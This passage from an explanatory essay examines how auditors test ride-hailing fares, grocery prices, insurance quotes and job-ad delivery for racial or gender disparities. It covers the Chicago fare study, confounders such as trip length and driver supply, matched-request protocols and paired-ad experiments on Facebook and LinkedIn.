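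None of these figures is in dollars. A d of −0.32 could mean a difference of a few cents or a dollar per mile, depending on how much fares vary between tracts. A court or a city council would want the actual difference in fares, which the paper shows only in charts.

### Causal wording and the companies' replies

In the abstract, Pandey and Caliskan attribute the disparity to "AI bias learned from ridehailing utilization patterns". They define AI bias as a difference in fares associated with the demographics of riders' neighbourhoods, so the phrase sounds causal but adds nothing to the correlation. They told Block Club Chicago that their findings "cannot provide direct insights on causality", though they maintained that the study precisely measured an unintentional disparate impact. They also acknowledged that they did not know how the companies' proprietary algorithms work, according to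 VentureBeat's *Researchers find racial discrimination in dynamic pricing algorithms used by Uber Lyft*.

Pandey and Caliskan's wording became more cautious in places. Beside a driver's screenshot of the Uber app, their paper states that a low supply of drivers caused prices to rise in the areas marked as surging. On their later conference poster, they wrote that the shortage "might have" raised relative demand, which "could" in turn raise prices. The poster's wording is accurate because they measured only an outcome gap between neighbourhoods. To call that gap disparate impact in the legal sense, they would have to show that a particular practice caused it.

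Uber praised this kind of research but said it was "important not to equate correlation for causation", and named land use, trip purpose and time of day as factors the study might have missed. Lyft first gave a similar reply but later told Salon that the analysis was "deeply flawed" (*Uber Lyft algorithms charged users more for trips to non white neighborhoods*, 2020). Lyft objected that the study had no demographic data on actual riders, that speed and demand were more closely correlated with fares than anything else, and that race played no part in its pricing.

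The objection about riders is fair because a white passenger going to dinner in a Black neighbourhood pays the same fare as a resident going home, and the audit includes both trips in that neighbourhood's average. The other two objections are weaker. A pricing rule can have a disparate impact without using race. And if speed and demand explain the fares, it still matters why speed and demand differ by neighbourhood and whether the company's decisions contributed.

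### Rival explanations

The length of a trip affects its fare per mile because part of every fare is fixed. Schneider (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Uber and Lyft Surge Pricing in Chicago*, estimated the companies' ordinary price list from the same city records. After June 2019 it came to about $1.87 a trip, plus $0.82 a mile and $0.27 a minute, so

fare per mile = 0.82 + 0.27 × (minutes per mile) + 1.87 / miles.

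At three minutes a mile, a two-mile trip costs $2.57 a mile and an eight-mile trip costs $1.86. A neighbourhood where people mostly take short trips, perhaps to the nearest train station, will look expensive per mile even if everyone pays under the same fare schedule. Pandey and Caliskan did not adjust for trip length. They suggest that residents of non-white neighbourhoods may have to travel further to reach restaurants and bars. If so, the longer trips would have lowered those residents' fares per mile and hidden part of a disparity.

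Taxi fares provide a partial check because they also include a fixed starting charge, which for Yellow Cab was $3.25 plus $2.25 a mile. If short trips explained the ride-hailing result, taxi fares per mile should also have been higher in non-white neighbourhoods, but Pandey and Caliskan found no significant difference. However, taxi passengers may make different journeys. The taxi records were also poor, with fares of up to about $90,000 a mile, and the audit kept only 10.3 million of 19.5 million trips.

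Traffic looks like a stronger candidate. At $0.27 a minute, a trip that takes five minutes a mile instead of three costs an extra $0.54 a mile. In the drop-off results, the effect sizes for seconds per mile are almost the same as those for fares: −0.31 and −0.32 for race, −0.25 and −0.28 for poverty, 0.70 and 0.69 for age. One would expect this if the companies charged the same rates everywhere and trips to some neighbourhoods were slower. It isn't proof, because short trips also tend to be slow and drivers may be scarce in the same places. Pandey and Caliskan also say that trip duration may explain the higher fares in non-white and poor neighbourhoods.

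Time of day could produce the gap even if trips had the same speeds and distances. Schneider estimated that surge prices peaked on weekday mornings on the North Side, on weekday afternoons downtown and late on weekend nights on the West Side. The audit averages all hours together, so a neighbourhood with a larger share of its trips at busy times would look expensive for the same reason as District A in World 1.

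The audit's averages may also combine the results of two different pricing rules. Schneider found that a disproportionate share of large surges across the city fell between March 29 and June 30, 2019, about three of the audit's eleven months. His best guess was that Uber or Lyft had temporarily made surge pricing more aggressive, though he could not rule out an error in the data.

Of the possible explanations, Pandey and Caliskan discuss driver supply at greatest length. They found that across the city, tracts with more trips had higher fares, as expected under surge pricing, but non-white and poor tracts had higher fares despite fewer trips. They concluded that demand could not explain the difference. But the file lists completed trips, not requests. If twenty people in a tract want a ride and only five drivers are nearby, the file will show few trips at high prices, which looks like low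 demand.

Drivers may avoid some neighbourhoods for reasons of their own. Fares were higher in tracts with more recorded crime (correlation of 0.47 for pickups), and Uber let drivers set a preferred destination twice a day. Some drivers also discriminate against individual passengers. Cobb, Mohan and colleagues (2024) simulated ride-hailing in Chicago and estimated that more than 3 per cent of drivers would have to discriminate by race to produce the cancellation gaps found in controlled experiments.

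Uber and Lyft also influenced where drivers went by paying bonuses for working in particular zones. An anonymous Uber driver told Pandey and Caliskan that prices surged in low-income areas after the company introduced bonuses nearby, and the driver's screenshot showed bonus zones next to Austin, a neighbourhood that is 95 per cent non-white. One driver's account is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would make the company partly responsible for the scarcity of drivers. However, surge pricing mainly responds to conditions where a trip starts. If scarce drivers were the main cause of the racial association, we would expect it to be stronger for pickups than for drop-offs, but the audit found the reverse.

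The mix of trips may also distort the comparison. The city's file does not identify the class of vehicle, so an area where more people order luxury cars will appear to have higher prices for the same service. Low-income areas appear to book shared rides most often, according to Vice's *Uberpool fare hikes hit low income neighborhoods in Chicago hardest*, so an average that excludes those rides probably overstates what people there typically pay.

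### Adding driver supply to the regression

An obvious response is to control for these factors in a regression, which estimates how fares vary with race while holding other variables fixed. A set of teaching slides, *Module 4*, includes a small simulation that shows the difficulty. (The slides describe the Chicago audit as a regression with controls for trip characteristics, but Pandey and Caliskan compared unadjusted averages.)

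The simulated city has 30 neighbourhoods whose minority share ranges from 5 to 90 per cent. Demand averages 10 everywhere, apart from random variation, and has no connection with race. Driver supply is 8 minus 6 times the minority share, plus some noise. The pricing rule is race-blind:

fare per mile = $1.50 × max(1, demand / supply).

Without the noise, a neighbourhood that is 10 per cent minority has a supply of 7.4 and a price of $2.03 a mile. One that is 80 per cent minority has a supply of 3.2 and a price of $4.69 a mile.

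| | Minority share only | Minority share and driver supply |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on minority share | 3.27 | −0.67 |
| Standard error | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.42 |

In the first regression, fares are about $0.33 a mile higher where the minority share is 10 percentage points higher. In the second, which controls for driver supply, the association is no longer distinguishable from zero. This is called a "bad-controls trap" in the slides, because driver supply is the mechanism through which minority neighbourhoods pay more.

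The second regression therefore cannot clear the company, nor can the first show that it is at fault. As in Riverside, the answer depends on why drivers are scarce, which the code does not show. If drivers would stay away whatever the company did, the replacement effect is zero. If the company's bonuses created the whole difference in driver numbers, then without them the two example neighbourhoods would share their 10.6 drivers equally and each would pay $2.83 a mile, so the replacement effect is the full $2.66. Each regression would give the same coefficients in both cases.

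The second regression estimates targeting, and in this simulation its estimate is correctly zero, but it can fail in a real city. Suppose nightlife attracts drivers and also raises demand, and the auditor has no measure of demand. Minority neighbourhoods tend to have fewer drivers, so one that has as many as a white neighbourhood probably has something that attracts them, such as a busy strip of bars. The bars also raise its fares. When the auditor compares neighbourhoods with equal driver supply, the minority ones will look overcharged even though the pricing rule ignores race. Controlling for supply introduces this bias, which the raw comparison does not have.

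Statisticians know the general problem well. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes omitted-variable bias, where a regression leaves out a relevant factor, from included-variable bias, where it controls for something it should not. The paper proposes estimating how well each decision would serve the decision-maker's legitimate objective, controlling for that estimate alone, and then testing how much an unmeasured factor could change the result. It applies this method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and finds that traditional tests can be misleading.

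This works where the objective is clear and measurable. A ride-hailing company has several objectives, including revenue, short waits and enough drivers on the road. Even if an auditor could express them as a single number, the value of charging $4.69 in a neighbourhood would depend on how few drivers were there, and the company itself may have caused that shortage.

### Later studies of Chicago fares

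Researchers still use the Chicago records, but the main later studies of fares address different questions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, tried to reproduce the pricing algorithm. They trained models on about 81 million ride-hailing trips from 2023 to predict fares from distance, duration, starting time and location. They then used the best model to estimate what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost by ride-hailing. The predicted fare was clearly below the taxi fare for about 15 per cent of these trips and clearly above it for about 1 per cent.

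The paper did not find enough evidence to conclude that ride-hailing companies charged more than taxis. Its formal test is hard to interpret because the paper states the null hypothesis in one direction and then describes it in the other. Either way, the test compares two kinds of service, not racial groups.

An auditor could adapt the method by using the replica to price the same trip in two neighbourhoods. The replica explained 70 per cent of the variation in fares, with a typical error of $5.35. More data might reduce the error, but the inputs would still not include the number of drivers nearby. If the replica predicted a higher fare in Austin than downtown for the same trip, the difference could reflect either a markup or the usual increase in fares when drivers are scarce.

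Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, were interested in drivers' pay, and they measured what passengers paid per hour of driving, including tips and charges. In 2019, the central region brought in about $60 an hour, which was 7 to 13 per cent more than the lowest region, the Northwest Side. By 2023, the centre was at $95 to $98 and the Far Southwest Side at $70 to $73, a gap that Dang and colleagues put at 30 to 40 per cent. The South Side and Far Southeast Side had also fallen well behind. (One caption in the paper gives only about $30 an hour for the far south, which does not match the text.)

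This need not contradict Pandey and Caliskan, even though many of the non-white neighbourhoods with high fares per mile lie south of the business district. Slow trips can be expensive for passengers and poorly paid for drivers at the same time. Under Schneider's price list, a four-mile trip that takes 12 minutes costs $8.39, or $2.10 a mile and $41.95 an hour. If the same trip takes 20 minutes, it costs $10.55, or $2.64 a mile but only $31.65 an hour. Low hourly takings also give drivers a reason to work elsewhere, which would make cars scarcer and, under surge pricing, raise fares further.

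The most recent figures come from *Chicago Ridehail Charts* (2026), a website that tracks the city's data monthly. It fits a standard pricing formula based on time and distance to each month's fares, then shows how far actual fares in each of Chicago's 77 community areas differ from the formula. This removes much of the effect of trip length and traffic. The August 2026 version highlights the Near North Side, the Loop and O'Hare airport for high prices, and shows that fares everywhere tend to exceed the formula at rush hour.

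The charts do not include demographics, and they describe a later market than the one Pandey and Caliskan studied. They still give some support to the idea that slow or short trips account for part of the 2019 result, because the most noticeable premiums after accounting for time and distance are downtown and at the airport. Those premiums could have several causes. Uber can now price each trip individually instead of using a list, and business travellers may order better cars. There were 58,357 active drivers in June 2026, according to the companion page *Chicago Ridehail* (2026), but the city's data do not show how many were waiting near the Loop, or near Austin, when a passenger asked for a price.

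## Sending matched requests to a live pricing system

An auditor who requests prices from a company, instead of collecting records of other people's trips, can choose what each request contains. The auditor can use two phones to request the same five-mile trip in the same class of car at the same hour, which removes several of the rival explanations for the Chicago results. Matched requests differ in only one respect, so the auditor can trace a difference in the response to that respect. The method follows the same logic as the paired tests at car dealerships, but uses accounts instead of people.

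In the earlier notation, a fare is Y = f(X, M), where X describes the request and the rider and M stands for market conditions. If two requests differ only in the account that sends them and meet the same M, any difference in price is targeting. The auditor controls X but not M, and M can change within seconds. What the auditor observes is therefore

price difference = effect of the account + change in the market between requests + effect of the requests on each other + measurement error.

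A sound test has to remove or measure the last three terms. It has to hold constant the exact pickup and drop-off points, the class of car and the moment the request reaches the company, and account for memberships, promotions and each account's recent behaviour.

Fossett, Luca and Xu (2025), in *Leaving Money on the Dashboard*, took many of these precautions to compare Uber with Lyft in New York City. For a week in February 2025, their software requested the same trips from both apps on one Android phone, in random order, using new accounts with identical rider details. They based the trips on city records and kept them at least two minutes apart so that one request would not affect the next. The apps sometimes matched the same address to different places, so the researchers discarded mismatched trips. In the remaining 2,238 pairs, the two quotes differed by an average of $3.53, about 14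 per cent of the fare.

However, Uber offered the test account a discount on 90 per cent of trips, and from the third day the discount was consistently about 30 per cent. Fossett and colleagues suggest that the audit itself may have triggered the promotion, because the account constantly checked prices but never took a ride. Their main result was unaffected because they compared prices before discounts. But an auditor who reuses a few accounts to compare riders could mistake this effect for discrimination.

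### Quotes from a fixed price list

Matched requests are much easier to interpret when the pricing rule doesn't change. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) studies pricing functions that always return the same price for the same profile. Its example uses car-insurance quotes that ProPublica collected from 34 Illinois insurers across 923 zip codes. Every quote is for the same hypothetical customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry, so only the zip code varies.

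A separate regression for each insurer relates the logarithm of the premium to whether most of the zip code's residents are non-white, the state's figure for average claims costs, and whether the zip code is in Chicago. Every insurer charged $34 to $158 more a year in majority-minority zip codes than in majority-white ones with comparable risk.

An ordinary regression treats the scatter around its fitted line as random. A fixed pricing function has no randomness, and the scatter exists only because a straight line describes the price list imperfectly. The usual variance formula, s²(Σxx′)⁻¹, is then unreliable. Huang and Hooker replace it with

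(Σxx′)⁻¹ (Σr²xx′) (Σxx′)⁻¹,

where x lists the attributes of a zip code and r is the distance between its premium and the fitted line. The corrected standard errors were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones, so the usual formula would make an auditor too confident about some insurers and not confident enough about others. (The racial gaps in Illinois were large enough to be significant either way.)

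They also test whether claims costs act as a proxy for race by measuring how much the coefficient on claims costs changes when they add the racial make-up of the zip code to the regression. With their corrected formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34 insurers and exceeded their 10 per cent threshold for 16. Two passages in the paper give the second figure as 17, but the paper names only 16 insurers.

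Their decision rule, an equivalence test, may be the most useful part for other auditors. A conventional test can miss a disparity because the sample is small. Under an equivalence test, a company passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within a tolerance chosen in advance. It fails if the interval lies entirely outside, and otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information". The result can depend on which tolerance is chosen. Garrison, the insurer with the smallest gap, charged 9 per cent more in minority zip codes. That was well within the tolerance based on the four-fifths ratio but outside the other tolerance, 5 per cent of the average premium.

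Several of the method's assumptions fail for live fares. The same request can return different prices a minute apart, so errors come from noise as well as from the imperfect fit of a line. The method also treats observations as independent, but fares quoted in the same minute reflect the same market conditions, and one request may raise the price of the next. Huang and Hooker advise auditors to submit all their requests within a short window, in case the company updates its model. That is sensible for insurance, but a ride-hailing system can register a burst of requests as a rise in passenger demand.

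### 174 volunteers and 30 routes

In March and April 2026, 174 volunteers checked fares for Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026). The main test covered 30 routes in 17 states, half on Uber and half on Lyft. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), lead reporter Derek Kravitz explains that between 33 and 65 people joined each of three online sessions. They entered the same trip and took screenshots of the price, generally within six minutes of one another and often within the same minute.

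Every route had at least two groups of prices that were 5 per cent or more apart. Across the 30 routes, the median difference between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4 per cent. Early coverage, including CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms* (2026), reported a median of about 50 per cent. Consumer Reports later learned that one volunteer had set the app to Uber Reserve, a more expensive service for booking ahead. Removing that person's five prices lowered the median from 49.8 to 42.4 per cent.

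A measure that depends on the extremes is bound to be sensitive to such mistakes. It also tends to grow with the number of volunteers. If quotes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the lowest and highest quotes would be about 15 per cent apart among 10 riders and 22 per cent apart among 50. Consumer Reports compared groups of prices instead of single quotes, but some groups must have been very small for one person to matter so much.

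The 42.4 per cent also appears to include promotions, which both companies acknowledge they tailor to individual riders. In the Phoenix area, 18 volunteers each recorded an Uber fare at 5:47 p.m. The fares ranged from about $55 to $60 before discounts, a difference of 9 per cent, and from $41.21 to $56.96 after discounts, a difference of 38 per cent.

Lyft prices for a route in Atlanta provide better evidence about base fares. At 8:26 p.m., 37 volunteers recorded prices for the same five-mile trip. The base fares fell into two main groups, one at $12.92 or $12.94 and the other 16 per cent higher at $14.99. After discounts, prices ranged from $2.28 to $14.99.

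Consumer Reports questions whether market forces alone explain the price differences, though it does not dispute the companies' statements that they don't personalise base fares. Its analysis did not control for driver supply, estimated arrival times, routes, traffic, the precision of riders' locations or network delays, most of which outsiders cannot observe. It believes these limitations do not substantively affect its findings. That is reasonable for the finding that riders saw different prices, but not for any conclusion about the cause.

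### The companies' objections

Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) objects mainly to the timing of the fare requests. A screenshot shows the minute it was taken, not the second the app requested the fare. Uber also holds a quoted fare for a while so that it does not change while the rider decides. Two volunteers whose screenshots show the same minute could therefore have requested their fares under different market conditions.

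Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, who reviewed the findings, told Consumer Reports that the test had "controlled for time and supply and demand". That claim is too strong, because Consumer Reports lists factors that the test did not control. A better argument is that many volunteers saw almost exactly the same price. On a New York route, 17 of 29 volunteers saw prices between $47.94 and $47.96. M. Keith Chen, an economist who helped create Uber's surge algorithm, sees such clusters as evidence of a baseline price.

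The clusters could still be a result of timing. If Lyft raised its Atlanta price once during that minute, everyone who asked before the change would see about $12.93 and everyone who asked afterwards would see $14.99. If Lyft had sorted riders into two groups, both prices would appear throughout the minute. The order of the requests would distinguish these explanations, but the screenshots don't record it.

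The companies can check. Uber said on June 16 that it could not match the volunteers' data to its own databases. By June 25 it had re-identified the volunteers and their quotes, and it told Consumer Reports about three user errors. So Uber could presumably compare each price with the exact time of the request and the number of drivers nearby.

Uber objects that GPS errors can make phones lying side by side appear up to 32 feet apart, which may alter the route or the pickup time. Consumer Reports did not control for this, and some volunteers had location services switched off. But when eight people called five rides from one conference room for CBS News, the fares that differed were often only a couple of cents apart. GPS error could easily explain the difference between $12.92 and $12.94, but probably not a fare of $14.99.

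Both companies also argue that the test may have raised prices. Patil (2026), the executive in charge of Lyft's marketplace, writes in *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing* that the algorithm treats several simultaneous checks of one route as a surge in demand. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who had audited both companies' pricing for the city of San Francisco, doubts that a few dozen people could have such a large effect outside a busy period. Patil presumably knows how the system works, but does not say how many checks it takes. The claim is easy to test because it implies that prices rise with the number of people checking.

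Finally, Uber points out that over 80 per cent of the original fares in the data it received were within 5 per cent of the median. This is compatible with the large differences Consumer Reports found. For example, if 34 riders are quoted $20 and 6 are quoted $26, 85 per cent of fares equal the median, yet the highest is 30 per cent above the lowest. Uber's figure also leaves out discounts.

In a July letter to the Federal Trade Commission, Consumer Reports (2026) reported that 12.4 per cent of the advertised discounts left the rider paying more than the median undiscounted price for the route. It considers these discounts fake. Uber replies with the example of a $12 fare reduced to $11 on a route where the median is $10, which is a real discount but would fail this test. Uber is right that some genuine discounts would fail whenever fares vary.

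Other examples are harder to attribute to ordinary variation. One rider in Florida saw $82.08 crossed out and replaced by $65.95, while 40 others were quoted between $65.93 and $65.99. The rider's screen showed the message "Fares lower than usual", which Uber describes as a comparison with past prices, not a discount. An auditor who recorded $82.08 as the base fare would find a $16 markup, even though the rider's actual quote was within a few cents of the others.

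### When prices vary but groups pay the same

A disparate impact is a gap between groups, so a spread in prices among individual riders would not establish one even if every objection failed. Suppose that of the 40 riders in the example above, 20 are Black and 20 are white. If all six of the $26 quotes go to Black riders, the averages are $21.80 for Black riders and $20 for white riders. If three go to each group, both averages are $20.90. The spread is the same in both cases. The volunteers gave Consumer Reports their demographic details, but its article compares individual riders and does not test for a gap between racial groups.

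Instacart, a grocery delivery platform, deliberately showed customers different prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests that the advocacy group ran with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union in September 2025. Volunteers filled identical baskets from the same store at the same time, choosing pickup wherever possible to keep delivery from affecting prices. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 submitted usable records. About 74 per cent of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, and basket totals varied by about 7 per cent on average.

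The market conditions that complicate the ride-hailing test matter much less here, and Instacart did not deny varying the prices. The remaining question is how it decided which customers saw which price. Instacart said that it assigned customers at random to test groups "by product category and location", in a statement that UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, quotes in a presentation. It also said that the tests never used personal data, demographics or individual shopping behaviour. However, Groundwork Collaborative cites company material showing that Instacart's software could use age, sex and household income in experiments.

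The researchers checked this by comparing prices by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart, first one factor at a time and then together in regressions. The differences were small and not statistically significant. This result is consistent with random assignment, under which no group should pay more on average for the same basket. It doesn't prove that assignment was random, because 193 people spread over five tests provide limited information about any one racial group, and the researchers did not collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests. Under Huang and Hooker's rule, the verdict could well be "insufficient information".

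Even if Instacart assigned prices at random within each store, its tests could still have a disparate impact in two ways. It might have tested higher prices at stores in some neighbourhoods than in others, or on products that one group buys more often. Comparing shoppers who fill the same basket from the same store would reveal neither. In December 2025 Instacart stopped retailers from testing item prices on its platform, but they can still set different prices for different stores. Instacart also still allows tests of discounts and promotions, according to Consumer Reports (2025).

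### A protocol for prices that move

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a ride-hailing company charges more when an account's name is common among Black Americans than when it is common among white Americans. A platform could do this without asking anyone's race. Lyft's privacy policy says the company may infer gender from a first name, though Lyft denies using gender to set base fares. The auditor creates pairs of accounts with similar ages, ride histories, payment methods and memberships, and assigns the names at random.

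The auditor first needs to know how much prices vary when there is nothing to find. Duplicate requests, sent at the same time from two accounts with the same kind of name, provide this measure of noise. If the differences between duplicates have a standard deviation of $0.60, detecting an average gap of $0.20 with 80 per cent probability at the usual 5 per cent significance level takes

n = (2.8 × 0.60 / 0.20)² ≈ 71 pairs.

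This assumes that the pairs are independent, so auditors should spread them over many times and routes. Seventy-one pairs sent during one rainstorm provide much less information.

The auditor should also randomize when each pair makes its requests. Consumer Reports' *Rideshare Deals*, a sign-up page for ride-hailing tests, invited volunteers to pick the session that suited them. If older people prefer the afternoon and younger people the evening, a price difference between age groups may be due to the time of day. Both accounts in a pair should request prices at the same moment, and the auditor should record the screen continuously to capture the second at which each price appears. Starting a fresh search each time, after any earlier quote has expired, reduces the problem of held fares.

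Phones can differ in GPS accuracy and connection speed, so the accounts should swap phones. Suppose account A is quoted $0.60 more than account B in the first round and $0.20 more after the swap. If the account and phone effects simply add up, then

- account effect = (0.60 + 0.20) / 2 = $0.40
- phone effect = (0.60 − 0.20) / 2 = $0.20.

Without the swap, the auditor would have attributed the whole $0.60 to the account. Logging in on a different phone might affect an account's promotions, so the auditor needs to analyze base fares and final prices separately.

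To keep the test from creating its own surge, only one pair should check a route at a time, with a gap before the next. The right gap is uncertain. Fossett and colleagues used at least two minutes, but a busy market may take longer to settle. The auditor can measure how its own requests affect prices by randomly assigning either 2 or 20 accounts to check a route in each session. If Patil is right, prices will be higher in the larger sessions.

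A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the result. The computer repeatedly reshuffles the name labels, recalculates the gap and counts how often the new gap is at least as large as the real one. Suppose the 40 riders in the earlier example were test accounts, 20 with each kind of name. If the labels made no difference, all six high prices would fall on the same kind of name in only about 2 per cent of reshuffles. The reshuffling must follow the original design, so in a paired test the computer swaps labels only within pairs. It must also move all of an account's quotes together, because one mistake can affect several of them, as when the volunteer who selected Uber Reserve got five wrong prices.

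The equivalence rule also applies here, provided the confidence interval accounts for noise and for requests that share a market. On a $15 fare with a 5 per cent tolerance, the gap must be between −$0.75 and $0.75. An interval from −$0.10 to $0.50 passes, while one from $0.40 to $1.10 gives insufficient information because it extends beyond $0.75, even though it excludes zero.

The company should not know which accounts belong to the auditor. Uber re-identified the volunteers after publication, so this did not affect the test, but it shows how easily a platform can trace such accounts. Kravitz also recalled Greyball, a program Uber used to show regulators in Portland a fake version of its app.

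A well-run test can detect targeting by account, which is closest to what the new laws on personalised pricing restrict. It cannot detect the scarcity in World 1, where everyone on the same corner pays the same fare. To study places, the auditor could request trips of equal length and expected duration from Districts A and B at the same moment. Market conditions would differ between the two requests, and the quoted waiting time would be only a rough guide to the number of drivers nearby. Comparing only trips with equal waits would come closer to measuring targeting, but it would also exclude from the fare gap any effect of the company's dispatch rule on the number of drivers. The auditor should therefore report the gap both with and without that adjustment.

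## Running paired advertisements

People don't request particular job advertisements the way passengers request fares. The platform chooses who sees each ad, and people who aren't shown it don't know they missed it. Auditors can learn more by placing ads themselves and counting who sees them.

### How an auction chooses the audience

An advertiser writes an ad, sets a budget and chooses who may see the ad, for example all adults in North Carolina. Advertisers call this choice "targeting", which is separate from any difference in how an algorithm treats people. The advertiser also picks an objective, such as reaching the most people or getting the most clicks.

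Each time somebody in that audience opens a page, the platform runs an auction among all the ads that could fill the space. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, scores each ad with a formula that Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) give in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The person sees the ad with the highest total value. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta bids on their behalf for each person.

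Suppose an employer bids $0.20 a click for everyone, and the platform predicts that 0.15 per cent of men and 0.17 per cent of women will click. Leaving quality scores aside, showing the ad a thousand times is worth $0.30 for men and $0.34 for women. A homeware retailer is competing for the same space and expects women to buy more than men.

| Viewer | Job ad, value per 1,000 displays | Retailer's ad, value per 1,000 displays | Ad shown |
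|---|---|---|---|
| Man | $0.30 | $0.25 | Job |
| Woman | $0.34 | $0.45 | Retailer |

Only the man sees the job ad, although the employer bid equally for both and the platform predicted that the woman would be more interested. Rival bids are the market condition here, as driver scarcity was in World 1. The platform applies the same rule to everyone, and the whole gap comes from what other advertisers will pay.

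### A science-careers ad in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, argue that this happened to a real advertisement. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), which ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries. The ad read "Information about STEM careers" and could be shown to any adult. The website bid up to $0.20 a click and raised the limit in 29 mostly wealthy countries where the ad was not reaching enough people.

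The ad reached over 20 per cent more men than women. The difference was largest in mid-career. The ad was displayed 45 per cent more often to men aged 35 to 44 than to women of the same age, compared with 15 per cent more often at ages 18 to 24.

Two findings suggest that the algorithm was not simply responding to lower interest among women. First, women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, at an average rate of 0.167 per cent against 0.131 per cent. This is limited evidence because the women who saw the ad were not a random sample. If rivals bid more for women, the ad wins only where the platform predicts that a woman will be unusually interested, so the women who see it will click more often even if women in general like it no better than men do. Second, Lambrecht and Tucker asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click and found no significant difference between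 men and women.

Nor were women hard to find on Facebook. They made up 54 per cent of its American users and were more active than men.

A third possibility was that the algorithm had learned local prejudice about women's careers. Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries using World Bank figures on women's employment, girls' schooling and legal equality, and none of these explained how many women the ad reached. The figures covered only 42 to 90 countries, depending on the measure, and the analysis put countries with no data in the same group as those that scored low. When they counted impressions instead of people, two measures were associated with the gender gap, which was wider where more women worked and narrower where more girls attended secondary school.

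The remaining explanation was that women cost more to reach. The website paid an average of 12 cents a click for both sexes, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because the bid limit was the same for everyone and prices were recorded only for auctions the ad won. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers for each group. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. Among people aged 25 to 44, the difference was 10 to 12 cents. A separate retailer's records suggest a reason, since women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket.

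The gap in impressions does not match the gap in price at every age. Men aged 45 to 54 received 37 per cent more impressions than women of that age, although the recommended bids were only about 3 cents apart. Similar ads on Google, Instagram and Twitter also reached more men. On Instagram, only about one impression in seven went to a woman, but ads cost more to show to women and women were less likely to click, so either price or click behaviour could explain that result.

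Lambrecht and Tucker call their study a field test, not an experiment, because Facebook chose who saw the ad and nobody randomised delivery. Nobody varied rival advertisers' bids either, so they seem right to call their evidence on those bids suggestive.

They also argue that publishing Facebook's code would not have helped a regulator foresee the gap. The regulator would probably have found instructions to keep advertisers' costs down, which look harmless. In the earlier notation, the code is f, but the cause of the gap lay in M, the bids of retailers who had no interest in science careers.

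### Two ads in one market

An auditor cannot control other advertisers' bids, but can make sure that those bids affect two ads alike. In a paired-ad audit, two ads run at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and differ in one feature, such as the job advertised. If men are cheaper to reach that day, or more of them are online, both ads should be shown to more men. Any difference in who sees the two ads must come from how the platform treats the ads.

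Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed this method in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They ran Facebook ads for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver to audiences balanced by gender and race. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) recounts that Facebook still delivered the ads to groups skewed by both. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) reports that a bodybuilding ad went to an audience over 80 per cent male. Ali and colleagues concluded that the delivery algorithm caused the skew, and that neither rival advertisers nor users' reactions during the campaign could explain it. The algorithm may have learned, for example, which groups tend to respond to a certain kind of picture.

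A later test produced the same pattern with different jobs. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) advertised jobs in artificial intelligence and in supermarkets to the same audience, which was balanced by age and gender. Facebook showed the artificial intelligence ad mostly to young men and the supermarket ad mostly to middle-aged women.

The market can still affect the size of the difference. Suppose rival advertisers value a thousand displays to women at $0.40, and the platform's predictions make one job ad worth $0.50 and the other $0.30. Women will see only the first job ad. If the rivals' value drops to $0.20, both job ads beat them and women may see either. So a paired test can establish that the platform treats two ads differently, but the percentage-point difference it measures is specific to that week's market.

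### The same job at two companies

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann paired ads for jobs that have similar requirements but are at companies, or in industries, with different proportions of women. The similar requirements meant that a platform could not defend its algorithm by saying it selected qualified people, as it could with ads for lumberjacks and taxi drivers, who need different skills. If the algorithm had learned from existing workforces or past clicks, it would show more women the ad from the employer where more women already work.

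The ads ran on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, each with a budget of $50, and every pair ran on three separate audiences. The ads used the objective most employers would choose, which is to find people likely to act on the ad.

| Job | Fewer women | More women | Significant gaps, Facebook | Significant gaps, LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
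| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the gaps ran in the direction of the existing workforces. (The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn's one exception. It describes the direction as the opposite of what was expected, but also reports that more women saw the jeweller's ad, which is what one would expect.)

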